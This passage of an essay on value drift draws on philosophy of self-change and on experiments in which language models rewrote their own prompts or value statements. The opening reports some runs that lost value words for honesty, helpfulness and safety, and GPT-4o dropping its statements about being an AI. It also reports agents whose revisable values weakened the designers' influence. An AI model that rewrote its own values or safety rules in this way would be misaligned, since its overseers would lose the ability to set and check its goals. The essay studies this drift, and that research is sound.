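Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and GPT-4o still used these words after a hundred rewrites. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt lost at least one of four groups of value words it had earlier contained (those for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty). One of Sonnet's runs ended with an eight-word prompt that had lost the words for helpfulness and uncertainty: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

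A prompt can lose words without the model's behaviour changing. When rewriting its prompt to improve itself, GPT-4o replaced about 30 per cent of the distinct words with each new version, for example changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded", yet the judge found no reliable difference in its answers. GPT-5.1 kept most of its vocabulary from one version to the next, but its answers tended to get worse. A designer who monitored only the prompts would have worried about GPT-4o and missed the decline in GPT-5.1.

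The stability of the value words is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models could change their instructions but not the trained network that wrote them. Whatever produced the word "honesty" in the first version was still there in the last. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than the other models' final prompts. A program that could edit its network might not have this source of stability.

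The run most like Gandhi's case came when GPT-4o was rewriting its own prompt to try to make itself happier. An early version stated that, as an AI, it did not feel emotions as people do. By the tenth version it had removed every reference to being an AI, and by about the twentieth it wrote, "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". GPT-4o approved each version, but nobody tested whether it would have approved the late prompt while running on the early one.

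Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, measured behaviour more directly. They gave Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values and had it improve a program over 15 sessions. The program, taken from a programming contest task, had to draw a polygon under certain constraints. In one set of runs the statement stayed fixed, and in the other the model could revise it in every session. Each set included ten runs for each of six initial versions of the statement, including one that said the agent had no values and one filled with irrelevant text.

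With fixed statements, the values made a clear difference. Agents told to value openness to change preferred bold redesigns, and all ten wrote programs that searched freely over different shapes. Agents told to value conservation, meaning caution and proven methods, all kept to a more restricted search and scored lower.

| Values at the start | Average score, values fixed | Average score, values revisable |
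|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When the agents could revise their values, the gap between the best and worst averages shrank to about a third of its former size. The openness agents did significantly worse than before, and the conservation agents did significantly better, so whether the drift was harmful depended on the agent's starting values. In either case, the designers' choice of values had less influence on the result.

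Liang and colleagues read the revised statements and found that most had grown to several times their original length and become specific to the task. A general value such as boldness may have turned into advice about drawing polygons. This reading was preliminary, and they did not test whether the new values would help or hinder the agent on a different task. The agents could not revise their safety rules, because the software restored the original text before every session, which served the same purpose as having a friend hold Gandhi's possessions.

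### Which errors accumulate?

Errors accumulate when earlier changes alter the standard for approving later ones. As Gandhi becomes less pacifist, he accepts a lower level of pacifism, and an agent that chooses imperfectly may leave the next choice to a less accurate successor. Errors can also accumulate under a fixed standard that leaves something out, because each update can sacrifice a little more of whatever it omits. A learner's errors can grow, too, if it keeps adding flexibility faster than it gathers data.

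Self-modification does not make mistaken beliefs or a mistaken utility function more harmful if the agent chooses perfectly, but no real agent does. Tětek and colleagues show that the bounds for these errors add up, so an agent with all of them has a constant loss from its mistaken beliefs and utility function, and its imperfect choices may add a loss that grows with time.

These cases call for different precautions. If an unchanged copy of the original Gandhi had to approve every pill, the copy would refuse the sixth. Comparing each version with the original would not have prevented the failure of the program with the time limit, because its test score rose from 0 to 5. That program needed a longer test. Errors of constant size are easier to discover because they are present from the beginning, so a designer can look for them before running the agent. The program that stops working at step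 67, however, would pass any test of its first 66 steps.

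## Can an agent choose its own goals at all?

An unchanged copy of Gandhi could refuse the sixth pill because it already had values to judge the pill by. Gandhi got many of those values from his upbringing, and if he chose any of them, he needed other values to choose by.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, states the difficulty as a dilemma. Suppose a man comes to value running. If he values it because it keeps him healthy, and he already valued health, he has only worked out what his old values require. If running has no such connection to his old values, he took it up on a whim or under someone's influence, so he did not bring about the change in himself.

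If he used to hate running, the change looks bigger, but the discovery that running is healthy still doesn't explain why he embraced running instead of caring less about his health. Perhaps he valued health more than he disliked running, in which case his old values determined his choice. If nothing determined it, the choice was arbitrary.

### Strawson's regress

Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), from which Callard adapted the dilemma, argues that nobody can be truly responsible for what they do. In slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

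1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally.
2. To be truly responsible for the act, she must therefore be truly responsible for what she is like, at least in some mental respects.
3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. She can make such a choice only if she already has some principles to choose by, such as preferences, values or ideals. Call them P1.
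5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must also have chosen P1.
6. She could have chosen P1 only by earlier principles, P2, and P2 only by P3, and so on.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Strawson defines true responsibility as the kind that could make it just to punish someone forever in hell. He accepts that people can change themselves in some respects, but argues that how they try to change and how far they succeed depend on what heredity and experience have already made them.

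If a random event in someone's brain gives her a better character, she is lucky, but she hasn't chosen that character. Imagining a separate self that decides whether to follow her character doesn't explain how she could choose it either, because that self's decisions would depend on its own nature.

In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman objects to the claim that people must have created themselves to be responsible. He argues that some of our ordinary ideas about responsibility support this requirement and others contradict it, so common sense gives us no firm reason to accept it.

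That objection matters less for the choice of goals, because steps 4 and 6 don't involve responsibility. They show that no agent can have chosen all its goals, since it must have made its first choice by standards it had not chosen, but they leave open whether it can choose some. The dilemma is still a problem for later choices, because it is unclear how a choice made by old standards could produce a fundamentally new goal.

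### Wanting to want something

People can notice a desire in themselves, disapprove of it and wish to be different. The philosopher Frankfurt (2005) thinks probably only humans can do this. His 1971 paper used this ability to explain what makes a desire someone's own. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also has a second-order desire that his craving not move him to act. A willing addict is happy for it to do so. A "wanton" doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

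On this view, an agent could make a goal its own by wanting to be moved by it, though it may not have chosen the goal. As Scanlon explains, the willing addict acts freely in Frankfurt's sense but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

Second-order desires also start a regress, because if a desire needs a second-order desire to approve it, the second-order desire may need a third-order one. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt's successive attempts to stop the regress. Frankfurt first appealed to a "decisive commitment" to one desire. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that such a commitment was arbitrary if it meant only refusing to consider higher-order desires.

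Frankfurt replied in 1988 with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum could keep checking it forever, but she can reasonably stop once her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a sum has the same right answer whoever does it, so agreement between checks is evidence that the answer is correct. Someone who keeps checking her desires by the same values will get the same result even if those values are bad.

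In 1992 Frankfurt suggested that a person need only be satisfied with her desires, meaning that she has no tendency to change them. This stops the regress, because satisfaction is not a further desire that needs approval. But the condition is too easy to meet. The men who ate the lotus met it, and so does a chess program that has reset its utility function to a constant 1. Peeters adds that satisfaction is passive, which fits badly with Frankfurt's view that people make themselves who they are by actively taking sides among their desires.

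Callard argues that approving or disapproving of a value can't create or remove it. Suppose a woman values her appearance, equality and independence. She can ask whether someone who valued only equality and independence should also care about appearance, but if the answer is no, it doesn't apply to her, because she already does. Or she can ask whether her three values fit together. She may conclude that she ought to care less about her appearance, but she will care as much as before until something else changes her.

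### Reasoning about final ends

A person can also deliberate about what to want for its own sake. Henry Richardson argued in 1994 that much of this deliberation makes vague ends more specific. A man who wants an entertaining evening has to decide whether he wants excitement or relaxation before he can plan it. His original end didn't require either one, so the more specific end is partly new, but it isn't arbitrary if it fits his other ends better than the alternatives do.

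Callard replies that he knew why he was acting before he settled the details. He could finish his work in the afternoon to be free later, before deciding what to do with the time. He was refining a goal he already had, not learning to value something new.

David Schmidtz described a process that comes closer to producing a new goal. Some ends, which he called "maieutic" after the Greek word for midwifery, are achieved by acquiring other ends. For example, a student who wants to settle on a career has to come to care about a particular kind of work. If she becomes a doctor and wants to heal her patients for their own sake, she would still want this even if she forgot that she had once needed a career.

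This weakens the first half of the dilemma. An old goal can explain why an agent acquired a new one without justifying the new one afterwards, as in MacIntosh's proposal for N's leaders.

But the student's wish for a career doesn't explain why she chose medicine over law. Her tastes and talents may explain it, in which case her old values largely determined the choice. If they favor neither career, she just has to pick one.

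Callard discusses a similar tie in Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must either stay with his mother or join the Resistance. She argues that he already cared about both, so either choice develops a commitment he already had. That seems right about him, but the student might have had no interest in healing anybody when she enrolled. She had a good reason to choose one of medicine and law, and only the choice between them was arbitrary. An agent can therefore choose a new fundamental goal for a reason, though it may have no reason to prefer that goal to its closest alternatives.

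### Acting on a value one has partly grasped

Callard's own solution is to deny that the earlier self has to set the standard. She describes a student who wants to appreciate classical music but doesn't yet. The student pinches herself to stay awake during a symphony, agrees to meet a friend at the concert hall so that she won't go to a film instead, and works for her teacher's approval. A music lover would need none of these tricks. The student has an inkling that the music is worth loving, and she does all this to understand what is good about it.

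Callard calls this aspiration, and says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a better reason. The student already understands part of this reason, such as her teacher's praise, but she will fully understand the rest only when she has come to love music.

In these terms, the dilemma combines two requirements. One self must set the standards for the other, or the change is random, and the new self must have a value that doesn't depend on the old self's values, or nothing is new. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self sets the standards. The student instead treats the music lover she hopes to become as the standard, and herself as an imperfect version of that person. Her present desires still cause her to go to the concert hall, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. Her later self only supplies the standard for judging whether those desires were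 good.

Some life changes don't involve aspiration. Callard discusses an investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since his teens, so he needed courage more than he needed to learn what to value. Aspiration also differs from medical treatment. A patient knows she wants to be cured and can leave the rest to her doctor, but the music student can't ask her teacher to appreciate music for her.

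The process is usually gradual. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason gives the example of people who decide to have children. They have often already imagined being parents and spent time watching or playing with children, so the decision is one step in a longer change.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, objects that Callard's aspirants have no real desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. If the student already enjoys some of the music, she has an ordinary reason to hear more, and we may not need her future self to explain why she listens. This is a fair objection to Callard's description of the student, but a little enjoyment would not explain why she works for years at something that often bores her.

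It is harder to say how aspiration differs from being captured by a new desire. A man who tries the lotus may later say, as the music lover does, that he had been looking for this all along. Callard regards aspiration as learning about value, so she can answer that he learned nothing about value from the lotus. That answer assumes that a person can be right or wrong about what is valuable, whatever her later self thinks. Someone who rejects this assumption can distinguish the two cases only by how the change came about.

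Aspiration doesn't end Strawson's regress either. Callard imagines a man who happens to be in Osaka, where the excellent food gives him an interest that he develops into a passion. She accepts that luck may have started the process but denies that it explains all the work that followed. Strawson could reply that the man did the work because of what he was already like. Callard explains how people can take part in acquiring a new value, but not how they could be ultimately responsible for having it.

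### States that trying can't produce

An agent that has decided which goal it wants still has to acquire that goal. Elster pointed out in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some states are "essentially by-products", meaning that people can't bring them about by aiming at them directly. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps an insomniac awake, and trying to be spontaneous prevents a person from being so.

People can sometimes reach these states indirectly. The insomniac can read a dull book. Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God, but couldn't, to behave like believers by taking holy water and having masses said. Elster noted that such a plan may also have to make the person forget it. A convert who remembers arranging his belief for its benefits has a reason to doubt it.

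Desires raise the further problem that N's leaders faced, because the benefit of having a desire is not a reason to find its object desirable. Suppose an aunt offers her nephew a million dollars if he comes to love opera for its own sake. The money gives him an excellent reason to want to love opera, but no reason to think opera is any better. He is in much the same position as the woman who would earn a million by intending to drink the toxin.

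The money can still give him a reason to go to the opera. If he listens carefully, he may discover what other people love about it and come to love it for the same reasons. His aunt's offer would then have led him to the desire without being his reason for it. This works only if opera has something for him to appreciate. If she had asked him to love a bowl of wet sand, paying closer attention would probably not have helped.

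Desires can also adjust to circumstances without anyone intending it. In the fable that gave Elster his title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. The change relieves the fox's frustration, but the fox didn't choose it. Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit what they can have, as the Stoics recommended.

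Suppose a pianist valued performing at 10 and teaching at 6, and then injured her hand. Her preferences might change in either way:

| | Performing | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 10 | 6 |
| Adaptive preference | 4 | 6 |
| Character planning | 10 | 11 |

She now prefers teaching in both cases, so we could not tell what had happened from her choice of work. The numbers are based on Elster's suggestion that people with adaptive preferences tend to place less value on what is out of reach, while those who plan their character tend to place more value on what is available. If her hand healed and she immediately preferred performing again, we might suspect that her preference had only adapted to her options.

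An adaptive preference is a case of value drift if it changes what an agent fundamentally wants, because she didn't choose the change. Character planning is a choice, but she makes it for the sake of a goal she already has, such as being content.

### What access to one's own code would change

A program that could edit its own utility function would avoid several of these obstacles. It could assign opera a high value without finding anything beautiful in it, and its next version would pursue opera for its own sake. It could do the same for a bowl of wet sand. No effort of will would get in the way, and the program could delete its record of why it made the change. This assumes that its goals are written in one place. A program whose goals were spread through a trained network might have to retrain itself, which would be closer to Pascal's method.

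Direct access would not end the regress, because the program would still need some standard for deciding what to write. If it used its current utility function, it would adopt only goals that served its current ones. If it used a random number generator, the new goal would be independent of the old ones, but the program would have chosen only to accept whatever the generator produced.

The program also couldn't write down a goal that it didn't yet understand, whereas the music student can work towards appreciating music without being able to define what she will appreciate. The program could give itself the goal "value whatever an experienced music lover values", but it would need a way to identify such people and find out what they value.

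### How preferences change

Formal models describe how preferences change, whether or not anyone chooses the change. In a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, an agent's preferences depend on which properties of its options motivate it at the time. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with Paris, a student choosing a university course. Medicine has a great professor, physics involves a lot of mathematics, and biology has neither. Paris's underlying ranking puts having both properties first, then the professor alone, then the mathematics alone, then neither.

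| What motivates Paris | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| Both properties | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Only the professor | Medicine, then physics and biology equally |
| Only the mathematics | Physics, then medicine and biology equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

If Paris stops caring about the professor, she switches from medicine to physics without having learned anything new. But her underlying ranking stays fixed. If it ranked an option with the professor above an option with neither property, and an option with the mathematics below both, no change in what motivated her could make her prefer physics to medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli add that this ranking is itself a kind of preference, so the model doesn't explain fundamental change. The model describes the first half of the dilemma, in which the new preference was already implicit in the old ones.

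Their own model allows fundamental preferences to change. An agent has a degree of commitment to each preference, which measures how hard that preference is to change. This differs from how strongly the agent wants something. A fickle lover may want someone intensely and forget them by the end of the week. Most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 to having $1,000, but reversing that preference might take a conversion to a religion of poverty.

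An experience pushes the agent towards some new preference with a certain intensity. The agent's preferences change if:

Intensity of the experience ≥ smallest total commitment to the preferences the agent would have to give up

In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Paris and another student, Doyle, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly and have begun to study it. Both then see a patient die, which pushes them towards physics with an intensity of 7. This exceeds Doyle's commitment to his preference for medicine, which is 6, so he switches to physics. Paris has a commitment of 8 and stays in medicine. New information doesn't explain the difference, because both already knew that patients die.

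The calculation assumes that Doyle can put physics above medicine without giving up any other preference, as he can if biology is his last choice. Suppose he instead ranks biology between medicine and physics, and holds each of those two preferences with a commitment of 2. To prefer physics to medicine and remain consistent, he must also stop preferring medicine to biology or biology to physics. The smallest total commitment he must give up is then 6 + 2 = 8, so the same experience leaves him in medicine.

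Strohmaier and Messerli think it is reasonable for preferences to resist change in this way, since someone who reconsidered her degree after every paper cut would never finish it. They acknowledge that an experience's intensity would be hard to measure independently of its effects. If our only evidence for the 7 is that Doyle switched and Paris did not, the model describes what they did without explaining it.

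The model also considers each experience separately. A hundred concerts, each with an intensity of 5, would never overcome a commitment of 6 to preferring films. The music student changes through this kind of repetition, so the model would need a rule for how repeated experiences weaken commitments. Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what determines an agent's commitments.

Even so, an agent in this model could influence its future preferences by choosing its experiences. Doyle could have spent a week in a physics laboratory before changing courses, and Paris could ask to work on a quieter ward. A program might be able to set its own commitments directly and make any preference as hard to change as it liked. It would have to use its present preferences to decide which preferences to protect.

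## Whose preferences should decide when goals will change?

An agent that can protect its present preferences, or bind a later self that won't share them, still has to decide whether it should. The later self will have its own preferences and will have to live with the result.

### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". Years later, he has lost them and asks her to revoke the document.

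The person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit allows an exception when the recipient's judgment is clouded. If a smoker made you promise never to give him cigarettes, his begging for one doesn't release you, and Ulysses' crew could ignore his signals for the same reason. The middle-aged Russian is calm and well informed, so the exception doesn't apply to him. Parfit suggests that his wife may still think he can't release her, because he is not the man she made the promise to.

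This depends on a view of personal identity. Parfit thinks that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories of earlier experiences, intentions later carried out and lasting traits of character. These connections can be strong or weak, as can the historical connections between medieval England and England today. When they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife is then like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children, because nobody is left who could release her from her promise.

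But the same view weakens the young man's position. Parfit also finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves by a promise, not their later selves. If the older man is a different self, the young man has given away an estate that someone else was going to inherit. His wife may have to keep her promise, but it doesn't follow that he was entitled to ask for it.

We may also sympathize with the young socialist because of what he wanted. Suppose instead that a greedy young heir expects to become generous, and signs a document that will stop him from ever giving land to the peasants. If his wife ought to help the generous older man escape the document, then the young socialist can't have authority over his older self simply because he came first.

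### Which selves should count?

Pettigrew (2018) struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he had watched friends become parents and come to value different things. This led him to the question he asks in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, whether such a choice should depend on the chooser's present values, later ones or some mixture.

One answer is that only present preferences count. An agent chooses in order to get what it wants, and it doesn't yet want what it will want later. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reports the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's view that standard decision theory already works this way, so changing preferences pose no special problem for it. On this view, the later self's happiness still matters if the present self cares about it.

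Pettigrew describes a man called Erik whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at ninety for an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If only his present preferences count, it seems that he should pay. A defender of this view can reply that Erik wants to enjoy the rides, so he has no reason to buy rides he won't enjoy. This reply doesn't extend to the Russian, who wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he will be glad about it later. If only present preferences count, the young man should bind himself and the older man should look for a way out. This doesn't settle which of them his wife should side with.

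Another answer is that all of a person's selves count equally. The date on which someone holds a preference seems a poor reason for ignoring it, and most of us would criticise a worker who saved nothing because he didn't yet care about being old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Meghan Sullivan defends this neutrality between times. But neutrality gives strange results when applied to past preferences. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has completely lost that wish and now wants to study physics. If her past preferences count as much as her others, they might oblige her to turn down a university place and join a band.

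We could instead count only the preferences that a person holds throughout. No self could then complain that another had imposed its values. This works well for Erik, who has always wanted to enjoy himself. But the rule decides less the more a person changes, and the Russian does not keep his ideals. He and his later self may agree that his family should have enough to eat, but that settles only what to do with a few fields, not the rest of the estate.

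Appealing to second-order preferences doesn't avoid the difficulty, because they can change too. *Big Decisions* (2006), by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had. He eventually had a child, became just as boring and was happy. Before the birth he preferred not to have a boring father's preferences, but he approved of them once he had them, so his second-order preference had changed along with the others.

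### A weighted sum

Pettigrew proposes a compromise between past, present and future selves. In a later account of his book, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. He says a choice on behalf of the collective should maximise a weighted sum of all its members' utilities.

Suppose a lawyer is deciding whether to stay in her job or enter a convent. Staying is worth 10 to her present self and 6 to the older lawyer she would become. Entering the convent is worth 4 to her present self and 12 to the nun she would become. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest:

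Value of staying = 10w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 4w

Value of changing = 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w

Staying wins only if w is above 0.5.

| Weight on the present self | Value of staying | Value of changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 8.8 | 6.4 |

Counting the preferences of past selves can change the decision. If her younger self has a weight of 0.1 and valued staying at 9 and changing at 3, staying scores higher whenever her present self's weight is above 0.4.

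The decision therefore depends mostly on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality fixes these weights exactly, but he takes up Parfit's idea that selves more closely connected to the present one matter more. He also argues that a person may owe something to a past self whose sacrifices she benefits from.

Weighting by connection makes an agent cautious about large changes. The nun would resemble the present lawyer less than the older lawyer would, so her satisfaction counts for less. If the older lawyer gets a weight of 0.5 and the nun 0.3, staying a lawyer is worth 8 and becoming a nun 6.4. This is reassuring if the lawyer is worried about joining a cult, but the weighting also counts against a change that would greatly improve her values.

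The weights can also change over time. In an example of Pettigrew's, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose giving is worth 10 to him now and 4 to his retired self, while keeping the money is worth 5 now and 9 then. Whichever self is choosing gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4.

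| When he chooses | Value of giving | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| In retirement | 6.4 | 7.4 |

Each self takes the other into account by the same rule, yet they still disagree. Fernando again has a commitment problem, and a trader could exploit his reversal. Pettigrew accepts that such agents can be exploited but denies that this makes them irrational. Fernando could avoid the reversal by giving each self a weight that doesn't depend on when he chooses, but he would then need a reason for those particular weights.

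### Do the numbers mean the same thing?

To compute the sum, we have to assume that a utility of 12 to the nun is twice as much as a utility of 6 to the lawyer. But a utility function represents only one agent's preferences, and doubling all its numbers leaves those preferences unchanged. If we double the numbers for both later selves, staying has the higher sum only if w is above two thirds.

Another problem arises when an option determines which self will exist. Suppose we subtract 6 from every number on the nun's scale. She ranks everything as before, but her life in the convent is now worth 6 instead of 12, and staying wins for any w above 0. If both options led to the same later self, the subtraction would lower both by the same amount and change nothing. Here it lowers only the value of entering, because the nun exists only if the lawyer enters the convent. We therefore need to know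 how well each life goes for the woman who lives it, as well as how strongly each woman prefers one option to another.

Pettigrew suggests matching intervals on the two scales. The lawyer and the nun might care equally about the difference between a day with toothache and a day without it, which would give their scales a common unit. To compare their whole lives, we would also have to assume that a day with toothache is equally bad for both. This is a substantial assumption, because their values differ and one of them may regard suffering as a gift from God.

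According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher L. A. Paul objects that Pettigrew's approach wrongly treats a person's future selves as third parties. She also doubts that we can make the comparisons it needs, and research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are hard. Her first objection seems weaker, because the Russian regarded his later self as someone else and a theory for people like him has to allow for that.

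### Approval that the choice creates

Asking what the later self will be glad of cannot replace the arithmetic, as two of Pettigrew's examples show. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She should obviously wait, and she would be glad if she did. But she would also be glad if she conceived now, because she would come to love that particular child and prefer having had him to having had any other.

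Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel, and she would regret either choice. If she wrote it, her literary standards would rise, and she would think the book poor and wish she hadn't bothered. If she didn't, she would keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them and wish she had written it.

Rachael Briggs proposes giving priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time over those she would have had if she had chosen differently. This sensibly excludes the wishes of selves who never exist. But it doesn't help Cheragh decide, because her choice determines which preferences she will actually have, and whichever option she chooses, she will prefer the other.

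The problem also affects people who steer other people's choices. One test of a nudge, a small change in how someone presents options, is whether the people it influenced approve of it afterwards. The lotus would pass this test, because people who eat it are glad they did. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

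### Opting, converting and drifting

People often change their values without treating the change as a decision. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways this can happen or fail to happen.

| | Does she see a real choice? | Does she see that it will transform her? |
|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes |
| Converting | No | Yes |
| Drifting | Yes | No |

A person opts when she knowingly makes an irrevocable choice that will transform her beliefs and desires. Ullmann-Margalit suggests Edward VIII, who gave up the throne to marry, as a possible case. Someone who opts remains aware of the option she rejected and may go on measuring her life against it. A convert feels compelled and comes to see her old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a peasant. Someone who drifts makes a series of small decisions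 and sees only afterwards where they have led. Ullmann-Margalit cites a study that found many lawbreakers had drifted into their careers without ever deciding on a life of crime.

Opting creates a problem for the theory of rational choice. A person can judge her options only by her present beliefs and desires, but after choosing she will judge what she does by new ones. Ullmann-Margalit compares the change to a picture in which figure and background suddenly switch places, and argues that the chooser can't work out her new outlook from her old one the way she could if she were only revising a few beliefs.

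She suggests breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can spend a term abroad before emigrating. But small steps can also lead to drift, as they did for Gandhi with his pills and can for a program that edits itself. A year in the convent may change the lawyer enough to make her want to stay. Before she goes, the lawyer can guard against this by writing down what would count as a reason to leave and asking someone who isn't going with her to read it back to her later.

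### Can we value a life we can't imagine?

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, takes the difficulty further with the example of choosing whether to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires are delighted, and they tell you that you can't understand the appeal until you become one. You might not trust them, because becoming vampires may have changed what they want.

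Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she fundamentally cares about. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. To choose by expected value, a prospective parent has to put a value on each possible outcome. If much of that value depends on what parenthood will be like for her, she has to imagine what it will be like. Paul argues that she can't, and so can't calculate the expected value of having a child.

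Paul's own solution is to choose according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, however it turns out. Villiger summarises two objections. First, Paul holds that the unknown value of an experience might outweigh every known consideration, so it's unclear why it couldn't also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, her solution doesn't help someone choosing between two transformative options, such as becoming a parent and joining a convent.

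Other philosophers have replied that we can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It would be rational to look. Pettigrew similarly treats the value of the new life as one more uncertain fact. If three quarters of women like the lawyer end up valuing the convent at 12 and a quarter at 2, its expected value to her later self is:

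0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5

With this figure in place of 12, staying wins if w is above about 0.37.

This reply seems good as long as the sample consists of women like her. Sarah Moss points out that this is hard to know. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't just assume her chance is a half. The lawyer has a similar problem if she talks only to nuns who stayed.

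Paul has a different objection. She wants people to make these choices from their own point of view, and thinks someone who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing authentically. But a person can decide for herself how much to trust her friends, and we don't think a patient is inauthentic if she asks others whether an operation hurt. The person choosing may also have partly grasped the new value already, like Callard's student of classical music.

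Forecasting data cast further doubt on a sharp boundary between transformative and familiar choices. Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. However, people may be poor at predicting both. The meta-analysis also covers only predictions about feelings, and a person can correctly predict that she will be happy while being wrong about what she will value.

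### Do people foresee their own changes?

The best-known evidence on how well people predict changes in themselves comes from *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. Over several studies, they asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. Thirty-year-olds expected to change less over the next decade than forty-year-olds said they had changed over the last one, and the same pattern held across the age range when people were compared with those ten years older.

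In another of their studies, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

One objection is that older people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this for personality against a survey that had tested the same people about ten years apart, and the remembered changes were close to those the survey measured. The check did not cover values, which matter more here.

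A second objection is statistical. Suppose a woman's concern for security will either rise or fall by two points over the next decade, with equal probability. Her best single estimate of her future score is her present score. A researcher who subtracts one from the other will conclude that she expects no change, even though she may know that she will change but not in which direction. Some of the gap could therefore come from uncertainty about direction. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, because someone who knows that her tastes will probably change should offer less for the future ticket, whatever her new tastes are.

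Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura tested the effect across cultures in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (2022). The gap between remembered and predicted change in personality and life satisfaction was larger among Americans than among Japanese. Its size evidently depends on how people think about themselves, not only on a general limit of human foresight.

If people underestimate how much their values will change, a weighted sum won't protect their later selves. The young Russian was unusual in expecting to change at all. Someone who thinks she is giving half the weight to her future self will really be giving it to someone much like her present self. She can partly correct for this by asking people ten years older whose lives resemble the one she is planning.

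### Directives written before an illness

Courts have to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences prevail. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) observes that courts normally enforce contracts that people have come to regret, but have hesitated to do so in matters of great personal significance. In the Massachusetts case *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a couple undergoing fertility treatment had signed forms that gave their frozen embryos to the wife if they separated. When they separated, the husband objected, and the court refused to make him a father against his present wishes.

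In some psychiatric cases, many people want the opposite rule. Someone with bipolar disorder may feel wonderful during a manic episode, spend her savings and refuse treatment, and then be horrified when she recovers. While she is well, she can write a self-binding directive asking doctors to treat her if certain signs appear, even if she refuses at the time. She might list three nights with almost no sleep and a sudden wish to sell her house. Dutch law provides for such directives, but an independent psychiatrist must make an assessment when the patient writes one, and a court must give permission before doctors use compulsion.

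Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed the views of 565 people with bipolar disorder in *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder*. Of these, 463 (82 per cent) supported self-binding directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were against them. Among the supporters, 89 per cent said their main reason was that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. The respondents had chosen to take part in an online survey and most had never used such a directive, so the figures are better evidence of how much directives appeal to people than of how well they work.

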